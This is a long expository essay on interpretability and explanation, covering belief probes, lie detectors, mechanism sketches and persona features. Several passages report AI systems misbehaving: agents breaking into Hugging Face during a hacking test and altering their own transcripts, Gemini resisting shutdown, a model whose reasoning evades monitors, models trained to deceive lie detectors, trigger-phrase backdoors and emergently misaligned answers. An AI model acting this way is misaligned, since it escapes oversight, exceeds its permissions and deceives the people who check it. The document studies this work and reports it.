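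J = average of ∂h(last layer) / ∂h(this layer)

Here h is the list of activations for a token, and the fraction is a table showing how a small change to each number at this layer changes each number at the last layer. The researchers averaged the tables over a thousand passages to separate a general tendency to say a word from its use in one context. They get a ranked list of words by multiplying a layer's activations by J and scoring the result as the model normally scores possible next tokens. Each word has its own direction in the activations, and the researchers call the patterns that combine a few of these directions the *J-space*.

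Researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, swaps like this put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88 per cent of trials.

That result is not surprising, because the researchers had chosen the directions for their effect on words. They also took concept patterns like Lindsey's and split each into a part inside the J-space, typically only 6 or 7 per cent of the pattern's variance, and a much larger remainder. They scaled both parts to the same strength and repeated the swaps:

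| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the new item reached the top five |
|---|---|
| The lens's own directions | 88% |
| The J-space part of the concept patterns | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

The remainder might have worked by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space. When the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed throughout the network, the 5 per cent fell to zero.

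The definition of the J-space still favours this outcome, since the remainder is what is left after removing directions that promote words. This objection applies less to an experiment in which the researchers injected the pattern for "lightning" while the model read a question about implanted thoughts. The injection changed which thought the model reported but did not make it say "lightning" elsewhere in the answer, so the pattern did more than make the word more likely in general.

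The most useful result for judging self-reports came from giving Sonnet 4.5 the same story, set in the past, with different tasks. When it had to predict the next word, it chose one in the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. When it had to say when the events took place, "past" did appear. The model had used the tense in both cases, but apparently made it available for report only when the task called for it. Ericsson and Simon drew a similar distinction in people between the information a process uses and the information a person attends to.

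The lens identifies only concepts that match a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues consider it an incomplete picture of what a model can report. A model may still be able to report a concept that doesn't appear in the lens.

### Motives in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they seemed to be motivated mainly by finding out how the test's automatic scorer worked, and not by stealing the answers. (Whether a model can have motives in the ordinary sense is a separate question.)

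This conclusion rests mainly on what the agents wrote and did at the time. METR had more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted for one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and written reasoning. By Ericsson and Simon's standard, these records are better evidence than reasons the agents give afterwards. They can still leave out influences on the agents' behaviour, as the experiments with hints showed.

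The agents had also looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined contained small alterations. There was so much text that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it said were often unreliable. METR also could not query the internal model most involved in the incident, so it could not test whether the model would behave differently on the same task with a suspected motive removed.

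In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models, and that models of this class could evade OpenAI's monitors when instructed to.

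## Whether an explanation must name the parts that do the work

Psychologists often explain a capacity with a flow chart of steps, without knowing which parts of the brain carry them out. Some philosophers consider such an explanation unfinished until someone finds the parts, while others think a good flow chart can explain the capacity on its own. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, can often identify a part of a network that affects its answer before they know what that part does.

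### A flow chart of memory

In 1974 the psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed that people hold information for short periods in a *working memory* with several components. One component, the *phonological loop*, holds the sounds of words. It has a small store and a process of silent repetition that keeps the sounds from fading. Silent repetition also turns written words into sounds so they can enter the store.

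In *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, Weiskopf (2020) describes the main experiments on the loop. People find "man, cat, map, cab, can" harder to remember in order than "pit, day, cow, sup, pen", but words with similar meanings cause no comparable difficulty. This suggests the store holds sounds. People also remember fewer words when they must keep saying an irrelevant word aloud, which would interfere with silent repetition.

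The most informative experiment combined the two effects. When people read a list while saying an irrelevant word aloud, similar-sounding words were no harder to remember than others. The model predicts this because written words enter the store as sounds only if people repeat them silently. Knowing only that similar sounds cause confusion would give no reason to expect this result.

None of these experiments shows where in the brain the store is, or whether it is in a single place. The shape and position of a box in a diagram of working memory mean nothing, unlike the width of the gap between two nerve cells in a drawing of them.

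### The charge that a flow chart is only a sketch

In a 2011 paper, Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued that a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism that leaves out some of the structure. Once researchers fill in the missing structure, the sketch becomes an ordinary mechanistic explanation. Piccinini wrote in *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a blog post announcing the paper, that functional analyses are "just elliptical mechanistic explanations". On this view, psychologists and neuroscientists describe different aspects of the same mechanisms.

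Piccinini and Craver worry that a theorist can divide a capacity into steps in many ways. If the steps have no connection with the system's components, they may be "arbitrary partitions" or only one way the system could have worked. Craver had similarly complained earlier that diagrams whose boxes correspond to no components either redescribe what needs explaining or show only a possible mechanism.

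In 2011, Craver and David Kaplan proposed a *model-to-mechanism requirement*. Under this requirement, a model explains how a mechanism produces something only if its variables correspond to the mechanism's components, activities or organisation, and the relations between the variables correspond to causal relations in the mechanism. In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver stress that a model has to reveal only some of these details.

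The requirement also doesn't apply to every explanation. In Siegel and Craver's example, Anna's balloon pops because she heated it with a hairdryer. The law relating a gas's temperature to its volume helps explain the pop without mentioning molecules, because heating the gas was one of the causes. But if someone asks why gases expand when heated, the law only describes what needs explaining, and a good answer has to include what the molecules do.

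By this standard, the wording of Google DeepMind's instructions can explain why Gemini resisted shutdown more often under some instructions than others, but an explanation of how Gemini turned the wording into an action would have to describe something inside the model.

The phonological loop is meant to explain the internal workings of memory, so the requirement to name the responsible parts applies to it. The loop model predicted what would happen when people spoke while reading, so it does more than redescribe their errors. It is harder to show that the loop is the actual mechanism rather than just a possible one. Jones and Macken found in 1993 that fluctuating tones disrupt memory for written lists, as speech does. The tones may enter a store for speech, or the store may not be specific to speech.

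### Steps without matching parts

Weiskopf (2011) replied in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* that whether a mechanism is actual or merely possible is a matter of evidence, which behavioural experiments can supply. Evidence from the brain can help too, but using it to test a flow chart doesn't turn the flow chart into a theory of the brain. Barrett (2014) similarly argues in *Functional analysis and mechanistic explanation* that psychological explanations can have force even when nobody knows anything about the neurological details.

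Cummins's example of a cook is a good test of this reply. Suppose we divide the capacity to bake a cake into weighing the ingredients, mixing them and judging when the cake is done. We can watch the cook do each step, then take away the scales to see whether the next cake is worse. The steps are real, although no part of the cook weighs flour or judges cakes by itself.

Piccinini and Craver's worry about arbitrary steps therefore justifies asking for evidence that the steps happen. Finding a separate part for each step would provide that evidence, but so would watching the cook. The steps in memory are harder to check because they are hidden. Making people speak while they read a list serves the same purpose as taking away the cook's scales, though the result leaves more room for other explanations.

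Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, defends Piccinini and Craver against earlier objections but thinks that functional analysis also involves the structure of a task, in a way mechanistic explanation does not. For example, when baking a cake, the flour has to go into the mixture before the mixture goes into the oven. The task requires this order whether a person or a machine does the baking.

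Weiskopf goes further, arguing that a good model can contain elements with no counterpart in the system. One of his examples is a 1992 model of object recognition by John Hummel and Irving Biederman, which represents objects as arrangements of simple solids such as blocks and cylinders. The model marks features as belonging to the same solid by making their units fire at the same time. Special links coordinate the units by carrying signals infinitely fast, which nothing in a brain can do. Hummel and Biederman admitted that this speed is impossible, but added that the task doesn't require anything so fast.

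Weiskopf thinks the model loses nothing of interest by including these links, since distant brain regions do synchronise their activity somehow. That is reasonable if we want to explain why people can recognise a chair from an unfamiliar angle. But if we want to explain how the brain synchronises its activity, the links are only a name for whatever does so, much as "dormitive virtue" is only a name for whatever in opium puts people to sleep.

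### What counts as a part

Part of this dispute depends on what "part" means. Piccinini and Craver allow that a component may be too spread out for anyone to describe its structure neatly. Weiskopf objects that almost any complex system would then count as a mechanism. He also points to four tests that Craver has set for a real part:

- it has a stable set of properties;
- researchers can detect it by independent methods;
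- they can intervene on it;
- it exists under normal conditions, and not only when something has gone wrong.

Weiskopf argues that elements of psychological models can pass all four tests. The phonological loop probably does. If passing the tests is enough, mechanists should accept the loop as a part, even if nobody has located it. Otherwise, they have to say what else a part needs. Requiring a definite location would rule out the widely distributed components that Piccinini and Craver want to allow.

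Calling the loop a mechanism would not settle whether it is a satisfactory explanation. Barberis, in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, separates Piccinini and Craver's claim that functional analysis is a kind of mechanistic explanation from their claim that these analyses are unsatisfactory sketches. Weiskopf rejects both claims, but a reader could accept that the loop is a mechanism and still think it explains people's memory errors well.

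Cummins takes a middle position. He doesn't tie each step to a part, but he wants independent evidence that the system has each simpler capacity. If someone explains how a child does long division by citing the capacities to copy numbers, multiply and subtract, we should be able to test the child on each. He would accept an explanation of how a cook bakes a cake that lists the steps, but would not consider it complete until someone had explained how the cook's body and brain make the simplest steps possible.

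He is also more tolerant of rival analyses than most mechanists. He thinks the same workings may be interpreted as two different programs, and both interpretations may be correct. The thousands of interpretations of the small XOR network would trouble him less than they would trouble someone looking for the single actual mechanism.

### Four conditions for mechanistic interpretability

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by the kind of explanation it seeks. An explanation qualifies only if it meets four conditions:

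| Condition | What it requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | An explanation of the probabilities the network gives to possible next tokens | An explanation of a whole product, including its search tools or the program that picks tokens |
| Ontic | Reference to things that really exist in the network | Useful fictions and rules of thumb |
| Causal-mechanistic | A step-by-step account of how the components produce the output | A mere correlation, a purpose or a general law |
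| Falsifiable | Some possible result that would show the explanation to be wrong | An account that could fit any result |

The model-level condition leaves out much of what people want explained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that people usually deal with whole systems, and that several agents together may behave in ways that studying one agent would not reveal. Their definition also excludes reading an agent's written reasoning. METR's explanation of the Hugging Face incident is based on the messages and reasoning of many agents, so even if it is a good explanation, it is not mechanistic interpretability under this definition.

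Hummel and Biederman's infinitely fast links fail the ontic condition. Vikrant Varma and colleagues explain networks' behaviour partly by the "efficiency" of their circuits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that this explanation may fail the condition too, because efficiency is a hypothesised measure and not a component.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's causal-mechanistic condition is stricter than Kaplan and Craver's requirement. Siegel and Craver ask for some details of the mechanism, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi want a chain from cause to effect with no unexplained gaps. An attribution graph with large error terms could meet the weaker standard but not the stricter one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept, however, that the right level of precision depends on the purpose. Someone who has to guarantee that a model is safe needs a more precise explanation than someone who wants to steer it roughly.

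To apply the falsifiable condition, researchers can ask, as Vilas and colleagues do, how likely the method would be to reveal that the proposed mechanism was absent. Vilas and colleagues suggest trying methods on systems whose design is known. Like testing on random networks, this guards against methods that report a mechanism that isn't there.

A part of a network need not be in one place. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests for whether a pattern of activations represents something. Suppose a pattern is thought to represent Texas when a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. First, the pattern should carry information about whether the text concerns Texas. Second, the model should use that information, so that removing it makes the answer "Austin" less likely. Third, the pattern should be able to misrepresent, so that copying it into a prompt about a city in another state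 makes the model more likely to answer as if that city were in Texas.

A pattern spread over thousands of neurons can pass these tests, so interpretability researchers already accept the kind of distributed element that Weiskopf defends in psychology, provided they can intervene on it.

Explanations in interpretability stop well above the hardware. The account of GPT-2's name mover heads leaves out the computer's transistors, and nobody complains that this makes it only a sketch. This supports Weiskopf's point that explanations can stop before they reach the lowest level. He compares this to explaining why a window broke by mentioning the stone, without tracing the stone's history back to the Big Bang. Mechanists agree that explanations have to stop somewhere, but they could reply that attention heads are components of GPT-2 in a way that the boxes in a psychologist's flow chart may not be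 components of a brain.

### Finding a part without knowing what it does

Vilas and colleagues criticise some researchers for stopping too early. These researchers may find a neuron that matters without saying what it computes, or map a circuit without describing the steps it performs. Such accounts are also incomplete, but unlike a flow chart, they name the parts and leave out what the parts do.

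To show what a fuller explanation would contain, Vilas and colleagues work through how a model might complete "The capital of France is". They use Marr's levels, with an additional one between the algorithm and the implementation:

1. The problem is to complete a fact that has a subject (France) and a relation (capital) but no answer.
2. The algorithm raises the scores of words associated with the subject, with the relation and with the two together. It then combines the scores and chooses the highest.
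3. The basic operation is a memory in which a "key" detects a pattern and an associated "value" supplies related information.
4. The implementation consists of the layers of neurons or the attention heads that work as this memory.

With invented scores, the algorithm would give:

| What raises the score | Paris | Lyon | Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Capital | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France and capital together | 1 | 0 | 0 |
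| Total | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Finding that a layer is causally important does not establish what it contributes. Suppose switching off a layer makes a model less likely to answer "Paris". The layer might supply words associated with France, words associated with capitals, or the specific fact that Paris is the capital of France. In the first case, switching it off should also lower the score for "Lyon", and in the second, the score for "Berlin". A researcher who measured only the score for "Paris" could not tell these roles apart.

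Alexander Ku and colleagues (2025) also apply Marr's levels to language models, matching methods from cognitive science to each level. Research on language models and smaller networks already covers all three levels. McCoy and colleagues' argument about probable text concerns the problem a network is trained to solve, the Clock and the Pizza are algorithms for modular addition, and the name mover heads are part of an implementation.

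### Why the behaviour needs careful study

John Krakauer and colleagues (2017) argue in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* that neuroscientists can't work out what a circuit is for just by recording from it or switching it off. Different circuits can produce the same behaviour, and one circuit can contribute to several behaviours. Researchers therefore need careful experiments on behaviour to learn what a circuit might be computing before they can interpret what they find in it.

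Research on Parkinson's disease, which makes people move slowly, shows how an explanation of behaviour can guide the search for the brain mechanisms behind it. In 2007 Pietro Mazzoni, Anna Hristova and John Krakauer tested whether patients slow down because they would be inaccurate at normal speed. They asked patients to reach for targets at set speeds. The patients were about as accurate as healthy people at the same speed, but needed more attempts to produce enough fast movements. The researchers concluded that the disease makes people less inclined to spend effort on moving fast. This gives neuroscientists a reason to look for signals about effort in the affected circuits.

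The same problem arises with neural networks. Vilas and colleagues warn that a network may appear to recognise animals when it is using another feature of the pictures, such as the background. A researcher who finds the circuit responsible might label it an animal detector when it detects grass. Testing the network on one picture of a dog in a kitchen and another of an empty field would be a good way to tell which it detects.

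Mechanists can accept nearly all of this. Craver himself holds that before researchers can explain a phenomenon, they have to characterise it thoroughly, including the conditions that bring it about, prevent it or change it. A mechanist would reply that this work establishes what needs explaining and narrows down the possible mechanisms, but doesn't replace an account of the parts.

Evidence about parts can also correct a description of behaviour. A psychologist might have treated remembering a telephone number for a few seconds and remembering it for a year as one capacity before H.M.'s operation separated the two. Krakauer and colleagues object to treating such evidence as self-explanatory, but they do not deny its value.

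### What would make an explanation complete

The positions differ most clearly on what counts as a finished explanation. For the psychologists and philosophers, the example here is how people remember a short list of words.

| Position | A complete explanation |
|---|---|
| Piccinini and Craver | The steps, together with the brain structures that carry them out, what each structure does and how they are organised |
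| Weiskopf | A flow chart that covers the relevant effects, with no vague boxes and with good evidence that its elements affect behaviour. How the brain carries out the steps is a separate question |
| Cummins | An analysis into simpler capacities that people can be shown to have, ending in ones that their make-up can explain |
| Krakauer and colleagues | A careful account of the behaviour and the computation behind it, together with the circuits that carry it out |
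| Ayonrinde and Jaburi, for a neural network | A chain of real internal steps from input to output, precise enough for the purpose |

Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition comes close to meeting all of these requirements. It covers the whole task and describes both the algorithm and how the network implements it. Nobody has an explanation this good for how people remember a list of words, or for how a large language model recalls that Paris is the capital of France.

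## Explaining behaviour by beliefs, desires and personas

People usually explain someone's behaviour by what that person believes and wants. For example, Anna took an umbrella because she thought it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Cummins points out that everyone knows the rules behind such explanations, though hardly anyone states them. People reason from their beliefs, get their goals from their desires, and adopt plans, called intentions, for reaching those goals. He finds the scheme remarkably powerful, especially if it includes beliefs and desires that people don't know they have. Researchers use the same scheme when they suggest that Gemini resisted shutdown because it wanted to finish its task.

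### Leibniz's mill

The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a machine that could think and perceive, enlarged until a visitor could walk around inside it as if it were a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another, and nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception can't arise in a machine. Cummins, who quotes the passage, draws the weaker conclusion that even if the mind is the brain, someone who looks at a brain gets data in the vocabulary of synapses instead of thoughts. He calls this mismatch Leibniz's Gap.

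To check whether a brain produces behaviour through beliefs and desires, we would need what Cummins calls a "psychology camera", which would show a living brain's beliefs and desires in a snapshot. Nobody can build one without knowing which brain events correspond to which beliefs. Until then, an explanation by beliefs and desires may describe a way of producing the behaviour that this brain doesn't use. Good predictions don't remove the doubt, because there may be several ways to build a mind that behaves like ours. When the predictions are slightly wrong, it is hard to tell whether the mind doesn't work by beliefs and desires at all or the theory is merely idealised, as most theories are.

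An interpretability researcher can read every number in a network, but is otherwise in much the same position as Leibniz's visitor.

### Patterns or internal states

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought we could attribute beliefs to a system without finding them inside it. *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (Zerilli, 2022) describes his three ways of predicting what a system will do, which he called stances. Someone taking the *physical stance* towards a chess computer would work from the laws of physics and the state of its circuits, which is too slow to be practical. Someone taking the *design stance* would work from what its parts are meant to do. Someone taking the *intentional stance* would treat the computer as a rational agent that knows the rules and the position and wants to win. If it has 20 or 30 legal moves, they can rank the moves from wisest to most foolish and expect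 the computer to play one of the best four or so.

For Dennett, an intentional system is anything whose behaviour we can usefully and extensively predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. On his view, the pattern in a chess computer's moves justifies saying that it wants to win. On the *representational view*, a belief has to be an internal state that carries a content, such as "the queen is under attack", and helps to produce behaviour that fits it, so a pattern in behaviour isn't enough.

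Suppose one chess program examines millions of possible continuations, while another looks up each position in an enormous table of good moves. If they always play the same moves, they are equally good candidates for having beliefs and desires under the intentional stance. A representationalist would check whether anything in the second program represents a threat to the queen, and might find only a list of positions with a move for each.

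Zerilli defends explanations of Dennett's kind for people who want to know whether an automated decision about them was justified. He argues that an explanation in terms of something like beliefs and desires is often enough for them, if it tracks how the system behaves. This is plausible for an applicant who wants to contest a refused loan. Such an explanation is less useful to a researcher who suspects that a model believes one thing and says another, because the model's statements are the behaviour in doubt.

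### Logging a model's thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) wants researchers to look for beliefs and goals inside networks. A *proposition* is something that can be true or false, such as "it is hot outside". Believing a proposition, wanting it to be true and supposing it for the sake of argument are different *propositional attitudes*. *Propositional interpretability* is the attempt to explain a system in terms of these attitudes.

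Most of the features that researchers have found represent concepts, and Chalmers argues that identifying concepts is not enough. If features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even identifying the whole proposition leaves out the network's attitude towards it. A model that believes a war has broken out differs greatly from a model that has a war as its goal.

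His proposed challenge is *thought logging*, which means building a system that records a model's main attitudes as they change. For a chess player, a very simple log might contain:

- Goal: win this game.
- Judgement, with 80 per cent confidence: moving the queen to f8 will win.
- Goal: move the queen to f8.
- Action: move the queen to f8.

Nobody can yet produce such a log reliably, and Chalmers expects the project to take decades. Like Ayonrinde and Jaburi, he decides what an internal state represents by asking whether it carries information about something and whether the network uses that information. Researchers have tested for both in a network trained on the board game Othello. They could tell from its activations whether a given square held a black tile, and when they changed the activations to indicate a white tile, the network chose moves that suited the altered board.

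Researchers have also edited what looked like a belief. They altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But the edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower. The edit changed only some of the behaviour that a belief about the tower should affect.

Chalmers expects some readers to object that a network has no mind and therefore no beliefs. He suggests speaking of *generalised* attitudes, which don't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal. This lets research go ahead without settling whether models have minds. But it also lowers the standard for what counts as a belief, so a researcher who finds a "belief" has to say how much of the ordinary notion of belief applies.

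### Four conditions for a belief

A psychologist can measure how confident people are by offering them bets. Language models can't receive winnings and may not care about money, so in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) recommend examining the models' internal representations. They propose four conditions that a representation should meet to count as a belief. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

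| Condition | What it requires | A way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right where the model ought to know the answer | It marks "Paris is in France" as false |
| Coherence | It treats logically related and reworded sentences consistently | It marks both "7 is larger than 2" and "7 is not larger than 2" as true |
| Uniformity | Researchers can read it in the same way across subjects | It works for cities but not for plants |
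| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | Changing it makes no difference to any answer |

Researchers can test whether a model represents truth by measuring accuracy, but only on settled facts. On those, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being something most Westerners believe, so a representation of any of these would score just as well. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts, since the number of stars in the Milky Way, for example, must be either even or odd. But what most Westerners believe may also be fairly coherent, so a high coherence score doesn't show that the model represents truth.

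Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity is partly for our convenience. A model might represent truth differently for every subject. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could read them systematically.

Showing that a model uses a representation requires intervening on it. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella over a newspaper for a walk in the rain. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation. But the change researchers should expect depends on the model's goals. An honest model and a deceptive one would both achieve their goals better with true beliefs, but they would say different things.

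### Training a probe for truth

The usual tool for finding such representations is a *probe*, a small classifier that receives a model's activations but never sees the sentence that caused them. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, describe a standard version. They give a model many statements labelled true or false and record the activations h at the final full stop, in one layer. They then train the formula

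probability of "true" = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here μ is the average of the activations over all the training statements, and w is a list of weights, one for each activation. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. Training adjusts w until true statements get probabilities near 1 and false ones get probabilities near 0. After training, w is the *truth direction* for that layer.

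In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported probes that were accurate on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", none of which contained negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences.

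Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found two directions in the activations. The general direction points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The *polarity-sensitive* direction points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't separate the two directions.

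An invented model with two activations shows how this goes wrong. The first follows the general direction weakly, the second follows the polarity-sensitive direction strongly, and the average μ is zero. Training on the two affirmative statements might give weights of 0.1 and 0.3.

| Statement | First activation | Second activation | Probe's probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 3 | 73% |
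| Paris is in Italy | −1 | −3 | 27% |
| Paris is not in Italy | 1 | −3 | 31% |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 3 | 69% |

The probe classifies both of its training statements correctly and both negations incorrectly. If the general activation were the stronger one, with values of 3 and −3 while the other had values of 1 and −1, the same training would give them weights of 0.3 and 0.1, and the probe would classify all four statements correctly.

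Poulis and colleagues found both situations at different layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4, a probe trained on simple statements about cities classified other statements of the same kind almost perfectly. But up to layer 10 it misclassified nearly all the negated versions, and it handled both kinds only in the middle layers. They conclude that the two directions in *Truth is Universal* reflect a stage of the model's processing, because that study looked at a single layer where the directions happened to be about equally strong.

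Even the later probes worked only within narrow limits. Probes trained on simple facts did much worse on statements that required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names, and had similar trouble with multi-step arithmetic. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement also changed the truth direction, and for simple facts the new direction was almost unrelated to the original. There is good evidence that the probes are accurate on simple facts, but little that these models represent truth uniformly. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion weights, so larger models may have a more uniform representation.

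### When a model plays a character

Language models can speak as characters with plainly false beliefs, so it is unclear whose beliefs a probe detects. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They defined the model's *default belief* as what the assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. They kept only questions on which the default belief was correct, and tested whether eight existing probes marked the characters' answers as false.

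In the simplest comparison, only the false answers follow an instruction to play a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. The researchers therefore also placed the assistant's true answers after the character's instruction. Many probes failed, especially in this version.

To find out what the probes were detecting, the researchers built three sets of examples in which truth conflicted with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the model had to put its answer to "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets, and the researchers tested the probes on "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. In another, false answers were more likely than true ones because earlier examples had rewarded false answers. In the third, the character privately held a false belief without being told to express it. Each of the eight probes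 failed at least one of these tests.

von Klinski and colleagues then trained a simple probe on elementary facts, including correct answers that went against an instruction, and it passed all three tests. That is encouraging, but they designed it after learning how the others failed, so the result says little about confusions that nobody has tested yet.

Beliefs are even harder to detect in a model that has learned to hide them. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. When models were instead prompted to lie, all four detectors had worked better on the more capable models. On the trained models, the three detectors that relied on activations or word probabilities did much worse. The fourth, which used the models' written reasoning, kept a balanced accuracy of 82 per cent, partly because Cooney had also used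 written reasoning to confirm the hidden beliefs.

### Believing and accepting

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that probes have a more fundamental problem than faulty training data, which is that they can't distinguish belief from *acceptance*, a state the philosopher Michael Bratman described in 1992. To accept something is to treat it as true for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. Someone packing for a mountain hike may think rain unlikely but accept that it will rain, because getting soaked there is dangerous. Given the same forecast, they might not take a coat for a walk in the park.

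Beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly constant across situations, whereas acceptance shifts with what is at stake. But like a belief, an accepted proposition guides action, can come up in many topics and has to be reasonably consistent with other things the person accepts. Friedman and Duede conclude that many internal states would meet Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief and also count as acceptance. A probe trained on labelled facts predicts the labels, which don't distinguish belief from acceptance.

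Their remedy is to study behaviour across many situations before looking inside the model. They suggest varying the model's training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. The tests should be *severe*, meaning that a model without the property would almost certainly fail them. They cite experiments by Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their views on questions such as banning single-use plastics and then gave them a related choice, such as which cutlery to use. After the models read or debated at length, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede observe that we can report and use this result without deciding whether the models believe anything.

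It is hard to distinguish belief from acceptance by behaviour, because a person whose belief hasn't changed will also act differently when the stakes rise. Suppose a model is 90 per cent sure that a file has a backup. Deleting the file gains 1 point if there is a backup and loses 2 if there isn't, so the expected gain is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, and the model should delete the file. If the loss is 100 points, the expected result is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1, so it should keep the file. An observer might mistake this change in behaviour for a change in what the model accepts, although its confidence stayed at 90 per cent.

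Internal methods could help distinguish belief from acceptance. A researcher could write pairs of prompts with the same evidence about the backup but different stakes, and others with the same stakes but different evidence. If a probe's reading changed with the evidence but not with the stakes, and changing the activations it reads altered the decision, the state would look much more like belief than acceptance. Friedman and Duede rightly say that designing such data is a research task in itself, but von Klinski and colleagues have done something similar for truth and obedience. The objection is therefore strong against existing probes but weaker against probing as a method. It also supports Friedman and Duede's main recommendation, since nobody could design those prompts without first working out how belief and acceptance differ in behaviour.

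### A model trained on insecure code

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported a surprising result that let researchers try a mental-state explanation on a whole pattern of behaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The 6,000 examples were requests for programming help, answered with code that contained security flaws the answers didn't mention. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. It said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous suggestions to users who mentioned being bored.

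On eight questions selected to show the effect, about 20 per cent of its answers were of this kind, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. On a larger set of questions chosen in advance, the figure was about 6 per cent. The second figure better indicates how common the behaviour was, though both are startling after training only on code.

Betley and colleagues also ran controls. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect. In another version, the training answers contained flaws only when the request included a trigger phrase. The trained model then misbehaved in conversation only when the phrase was present, so tests without the phrase would have missed the problem.

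A natural explanation is that the model had learned to write as a malicious character would. Somebody who slips security flaws into a stranger's program is probably untrustworthy in other ways, but providing them for a class doesn't suggest this. This explains why the user's request mattered, but so far it describes only the model's behaviour.

Later in 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the character in the model's internal features in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning on bad examples. They then took the features that had become more active and tested their effects by adding or subtracting their directions. The feature that mattered most was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening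 it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. Further training on a few hundred good examples also restored normal behaviour.

Two other groups found directions with similar effects in open models. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Anna Soligo and colleagues extracted a direction from one misaligned model. Removing it from other models trained on different harmful data greatly reduced their misalignment too. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, found their directions before any fine-tuning. They told a model to display a trait such as being evil in some runs and to avoid it in others, then took the difference between the average activations, much as Lindsey did to find a pattern for a single word. They then fine-tuned models on many sets of examples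 and measured how far each model's activations had moved in that direction. The movement correlated strongly with how much of the trait the models later showed, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97.

Models can also change character without any new training. Von Klinski and colleagues cite 2026 work by Lu and colleagues, in which models talking to emotionally vulnerable users drifted from the assistant's character and sometimes encouraged suicidal thoughts.

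### Whether "persona" names a cause

Citing a toxic persona explains the harmful answers better than a dormitive virtue explains sleep, because the answers aren't the only evidence for the persona. Researchers can also recognise the OpenAI feature by its activity on fictional villains' lines, which have nothing to do with insecure code, and changing the feature changes the answers. This is good evidence that something the feature measures helps to cause the misbehaviour. The evidence is slightly weaker than it sounds, because Wang and colleagues chose the feature partly for its effect on misaligned answers. This is less of a concern for Soligo and colleagues' result, since their direction worked in models it hadn't come from.

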